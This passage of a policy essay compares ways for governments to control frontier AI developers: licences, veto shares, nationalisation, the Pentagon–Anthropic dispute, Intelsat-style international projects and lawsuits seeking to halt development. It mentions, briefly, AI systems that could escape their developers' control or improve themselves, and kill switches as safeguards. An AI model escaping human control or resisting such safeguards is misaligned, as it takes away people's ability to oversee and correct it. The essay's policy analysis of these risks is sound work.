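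Other governments cannot take shares in American companies as easily, but they can tax what their own residents buy. A consumption tax on AI subscriptions in Kenya would raise money for Kenya without the US government's permission. The tax would not apply to the profits of a developer that kept its best AI for its own use, and it would not give people outside the United States any say in how the developer used that AI.

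### Income without influence

A yearly payment would replace some of the wages people lost to AI, but not the bargaining power they had as workers. A future government could cut the payments, and people without jobs could not strike to get them back.

Wilkins and Tucker see public shareholdings as a way to give people a say in how a few companies change their lives. This is the best argument for governments to take voting rights as well as money from AI companies. They acknowledge that the Trump administration bought its stakes with almost no public debate, so a government can easily own shares without giving the public a say.

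Under Sanders's bill, ordinary Americans would influence AI companies only through the politicians who chose the commissioners. A president could gain influence over every leading developer at once. The bill restricts this danger by letting Congress control the list of candidates and by limiting each party to four of the seven commissioners. But its summary gives no rule for dismissing commissioners, and a president who could dismiss one for blocking a project would have far more power over the companies than the public would.

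## Licences, state control and international projects

A president can control AI companies without the government owning shares in them. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The table lists five ways governments can take decisions away from a developer, from weakest to strongest.

| Design | Who decides | What the company keeps | New incentive problem |
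|---|---|---|---|
| Access before release | The company, after officials have examined the model | Everything, including the final decision | Officials may want to use a dangerous ability, not just guard against it |
| Licence | A regulator | Ownership, profits and daily management | Officials may refuse too much, or favour their friends |
| State veto share | The company proposes, and the government can refuse | Profits and daily management | The government can demand unrelated favours in return for its consent |
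| Nationalisation | The government | Compensation for its owners, and perhaps a contract to do the work | The owner of AGI also commands the police and the army |
| International project | Member states, by vote | A contract to build the models | A monopoly whose members profit from what they are supposed to restrain |

### Access before release

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary system to give the government early access to AI models. The head of the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency, decides which models the system covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer helps the government choose. Under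 one clause, the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The 30-day review could allow enough time to warn banks and hospitals about security holes before criminals find them. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers may decline to take part, that the criteria may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. Because the test measures only hacking ability, the order would not cover a model that could help an amateur make a biological virus but was bad at breaking into computers. If a developer kept its best AI for internal use, there would also be no release to start the 30 days.

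The NSA has mixed motives too. It protects American networks, but it also breaks into foreign ones, so it may prefer to keep quiet about some of the security holes a new model finds.

### From voluntary access to a licence

Under a licensing system, a company may not release a model until the government approves it. The United States came close to having such a system within weeks of the order.

On June 12 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but the American public lost access too. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whom it had first identified to the government. Altman called this "bad news". On July 8 the administration approved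 a general release.

OpenAI could have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June, although the first think tank is on the left and the second on the right.

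The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but mainly objects that nobody outside can check how the government uses this power. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Writing in *The Many Open Questions* in October, Conner (2026) still could not tell which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress imagines a president naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. A president could also hold up one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested.

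A licence with published rules would make this sort of favouritism much harder. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the dangerous details of the tests secret while publishing a simple threshold, such as computing power, so that developers at least know whether they face a review.

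Medicines already need approval before sale, but AI is harder to test. A drug is a fixed compound, while Just Security explains that an AI model's behaviour depends on further training, what its users ask and which other systems it connects to, and that experts still disagree about how to measure many of the dangers. A regulator would therefore need to keep checking a model after approving it.

Even an honest regulator might be too cautious. In the invented example from earlier, a disaster would do $100 trillion of harm. If more testing cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%, releasing the AGI is worth about $800 billion on average to everyone together. But the official who approves it will get little credit if it goes well and most of the blame if it doesn't. If the official delays approval, nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a medicine had arrived sooner. An official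 who hopes for a job at a developer has the opposite incentive.

The government also has to decide what needs a licence. If only releases need one, a company can avoid the regulator by using its AGI internally. Requiring a licence for large training runs and for internal use would fix this, though inspectors would have to work inside the company to enforce it. Neither kind of licence would restrain foreign companies. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the Trump framework doesn't cover open models, which anyone can download, including Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

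### A veto share held by the state

A government can also hold a special share, often called a golden share, that gives it no profits but lets it block certain decisions. The US government took one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share lets the government stop U.S. Steel from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, for example.

At an AI developer, the decisions that need government consent might include starting a very large training run, letting a new model do AI research, moving models abroad and selling the company. This would cover internal decisions that a licence to release models would not cover. It could also protect a mission entity such as Anthropic's trust, because the government could refuse consent if the company's founders and investors agreed to abolish it.

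However, the government could not use a veto to make a company repair a model or withdraw an approved one, unless approvals expired and the company had to apply again.

The bigger danger is that the government would use its consent to extract concessions. Suppose a merger would make a developer's owners $20 billion richer, and the government says it will agree if the company drops its ban on using its AI for surveillance. Refusing would cost the owners $20 billion, so most companies would give in, and the public might never find out. The terms of the share should therefore let the government object only on listed grounds, such as safety, and require it to give written reasons that the company can challenge in court.

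### Nationalisation

If a government nationalises a developer, it makes the company's decisions itself. The US Constitution requires the US government to pay for private property it takes, and at recent prices OpenAI and Anthropic together would cost about $2.5 trillion. The company's managers might stay on as contractors, since governments have few AI specialists of their own.

Nationalisation would remove the private owners' reason to take risks with other people's lives. In the invented example, a government that counted the harm to everyone would turn down the early release that the owners wanted. But companies that expected to be nationalised could behave worse beforehand. If investors expected the government to pay the full market price, they would still want their company to reach AGI first, because that would raise the price. If they expected much less, they would have a reason to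 move the company abroad or hide its progress.

A government might also race as hard as a company. *Racing to the Precipice* models an AI race in which teams take more risks when they dislike a rival winning. The United States and China probably fear each other's success more than OpenAI and Anthropic fear each other's.

Nationalisation would also make it easier for a president to seize power with AGI, because the same person would control the AGI, the police and the army.

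### Does the government stand for the public?

Handing decisions to the government helps the public only if the government acts in the public's interest. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over this question in 2026.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion to summarise what happened next. In January Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his staff to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept this term, and Anthropic refused. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's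 products within 180 days.

The Pentagon has a serious argument against Anthropic's restrictions. Voters elect the government, and Congress and the courts limit what it may do, whereas Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, is unelected. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked only for lawful uses. A commander can't stop during a battle to argue with a software company about its terms. As Eastman (2026) puts it in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations.

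Anthropic replies that the government did much more than take its business elsewhere. It argues in its request for a new hearing, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the Pentagon now has "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that they are hostile. It also says Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

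The courts have split. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one, holding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk to national security. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

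The Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic, an American company, a security risk is harder to defend than a decision not to buy Claude would have been, because Anthropic had stated its conditions openly and other companies were willing to do the work. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal therefore didn't stop the Pentagon from getting AI, though it made the disagreement public.

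Neither Anthropic nor the government reliably represents the public. Americans might reasonably want a company to refuse to help the government watch them and still not want it to decide how their army fights. But they found out about the dispute because the company and the government were separate and each could take the other to court. If the government had owned Anthropic, Hegseth could have removed both bans with an internal memo.

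### A CERN for AI

Sharing control among several countries would make it harder for one leader to misuse AGI. One model is CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its member states pay according to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. CERN publishes its results and does no military work.

CERN's approach suits particle physics because discovering a new particle earns little money. It would suit AGI less well. The United States would have the same vote as Slovakia, and publishing the results would give everyone dangerous AI models. CERN also makes no profits, so it has no rules for dividing them. The approach would work better for AI safety research, which countries can share without losing much.

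### Intelsat: the precedent

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes a more commercial model. Intelsat was an international organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964.

Members invested money and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it used the system. The United States began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. But 14 kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members, so the United States had to win over some of the Europeans. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada,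 Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

The United States could have built the Intelsat satellite network alone. It chose partners partly to impress developing countries during the Cold War, and partly because it expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly serving only rich countries, where most of the calls were. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969. In return for early control, the United States promised to renegotiate later, and from 1973 its vote could not exceed 40%.

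#### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) draws on this history to propose a detailed plan. It defines AGI strictly, as a system that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can.

The project's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. The project would own the models and hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to build them. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project without its permission.

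| Holder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that follow the rules, members or not | 10% |
| Countries and companies that join later and buy in | 23% |

If the project paid out $1 trillion a year, the American share would be about $1,500 per American. All countries would share the 10%, with half divided equally among them and half divided by population, so Kenya would get roughly $600 million, or about $11 per person. That is not much, but Kenya would not have had to invest anything, and no developer now owes Kenyans a share of its profits.

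Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies' shares would carry no votes, so the United States could win ordinary votes by itself. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States could reach that threshold alone too, because it would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points. The plan's real protection is its second condition, that two-thirds of the founders must also agree, so the United States would need five of the other eight. The draft treaty at the end of the plan omits this condition, which any actual treaty should include.

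The plan also has physical safeguards in case the United States ignores the votes. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and each country would hold part of the encrypted models.

#### Would anyone join?

The United States would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips from a joint project with its allies. It depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that make advanced chips and on Taiwan's TSMC for many of the chips, so its allies have more bargaining power than they did in 1964. They could threaten to withhold supplies or sell them to China. The allies would join because they might otherwise have no influence over AGI.

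But a president who thought American companies were about to win would see little reason to share. AGI also has far greater military uses than satellites did, and US export law already made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems. China could join and buy shares, but it would be a latecomer to a project with a US majority and might prefer to build its own.

The project would also have the same problem as Sanders's fund, because every member government would lose money by voting for a delay. The plan would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that the project could get far enough ahead of outsiders to slow down at dangerous moments. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. Getting AGI sooner is worthwhile only if the members do slow down once they are ahead.

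### The case for stopping

All of these designs still let somebody build AGI. If nobody knows how to control it, choosing a better owner or regulator won't help much.

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits say violate California's Unfair Competition Law: letting AI improve itself, developing AGI or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

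The complaint relies heavily on executives' statements. It quotes Altman predicting in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and adding, "In the meantime, there will be great companies created." Amodei has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), the nonprofits say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

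The quotations are good evidence that these executives thought AI was dangerous, but making a frightening forecast isn't illegal. The hacks of other companies' computers are better evidence for the plaintiffs, because they have already happened. Even so, a judge would have to decide what counts as an advanced model and then supervise five of the world's most powerful companies, perhaps for years. Judges are usually reluctant to do this, and Congress would be better placed to impose a ban.

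A court order would have a big advantage over a voluntary pause because it would bind all five companies at once, without an agreement between them that might break antitrust law. But it would not bind Safe Superintelligence or any Chinese developer. If those developers carried on, they would eventually take the lead. A lasting stop would therefore need a treaty, with inspections of data centres in every country that could build AGI.

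In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, which would amount to a licence run by a court. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the request is still pending. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight other states want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values.

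### The case for several private companies

A single public project might be more dangerous than several competing companies, which could use their AI to expose each other's abuses. Researchers who object to what one company is doing can also move to another. Forethought tentatively prefers an international project, but one of its main doubts is that well-regulated private companies might concentrate power less.

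Private companies also exist already, whereas a treaty could take years. Companies could sell shares around the world, giving people abroad some of the profits, while governments set the safety rules. Foreign shareholders would get very little control, as Anthropic's small investors have found, but they would not have to wait for a treaty.

The main argument against having several AGI projects is that competing companies may race and cut corners. The choice therefore depends partly on how likely AGI is to escape everyone's control. If that is likely, a single project looks safer because it can go slowly. Having several owners looks safer if AGI will probably do what they tell it, because none of them can easily dominate the rest.

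Governments can reduce both dangers by setting the same licence conditions for every company, including limits on how fast it may train more powerful models and how it may use them internally. The companies would remain separate, but none could get ahead by skipping the tests. They would need to see that the same rules applied to everyone, so the government could not keep the framework secret.
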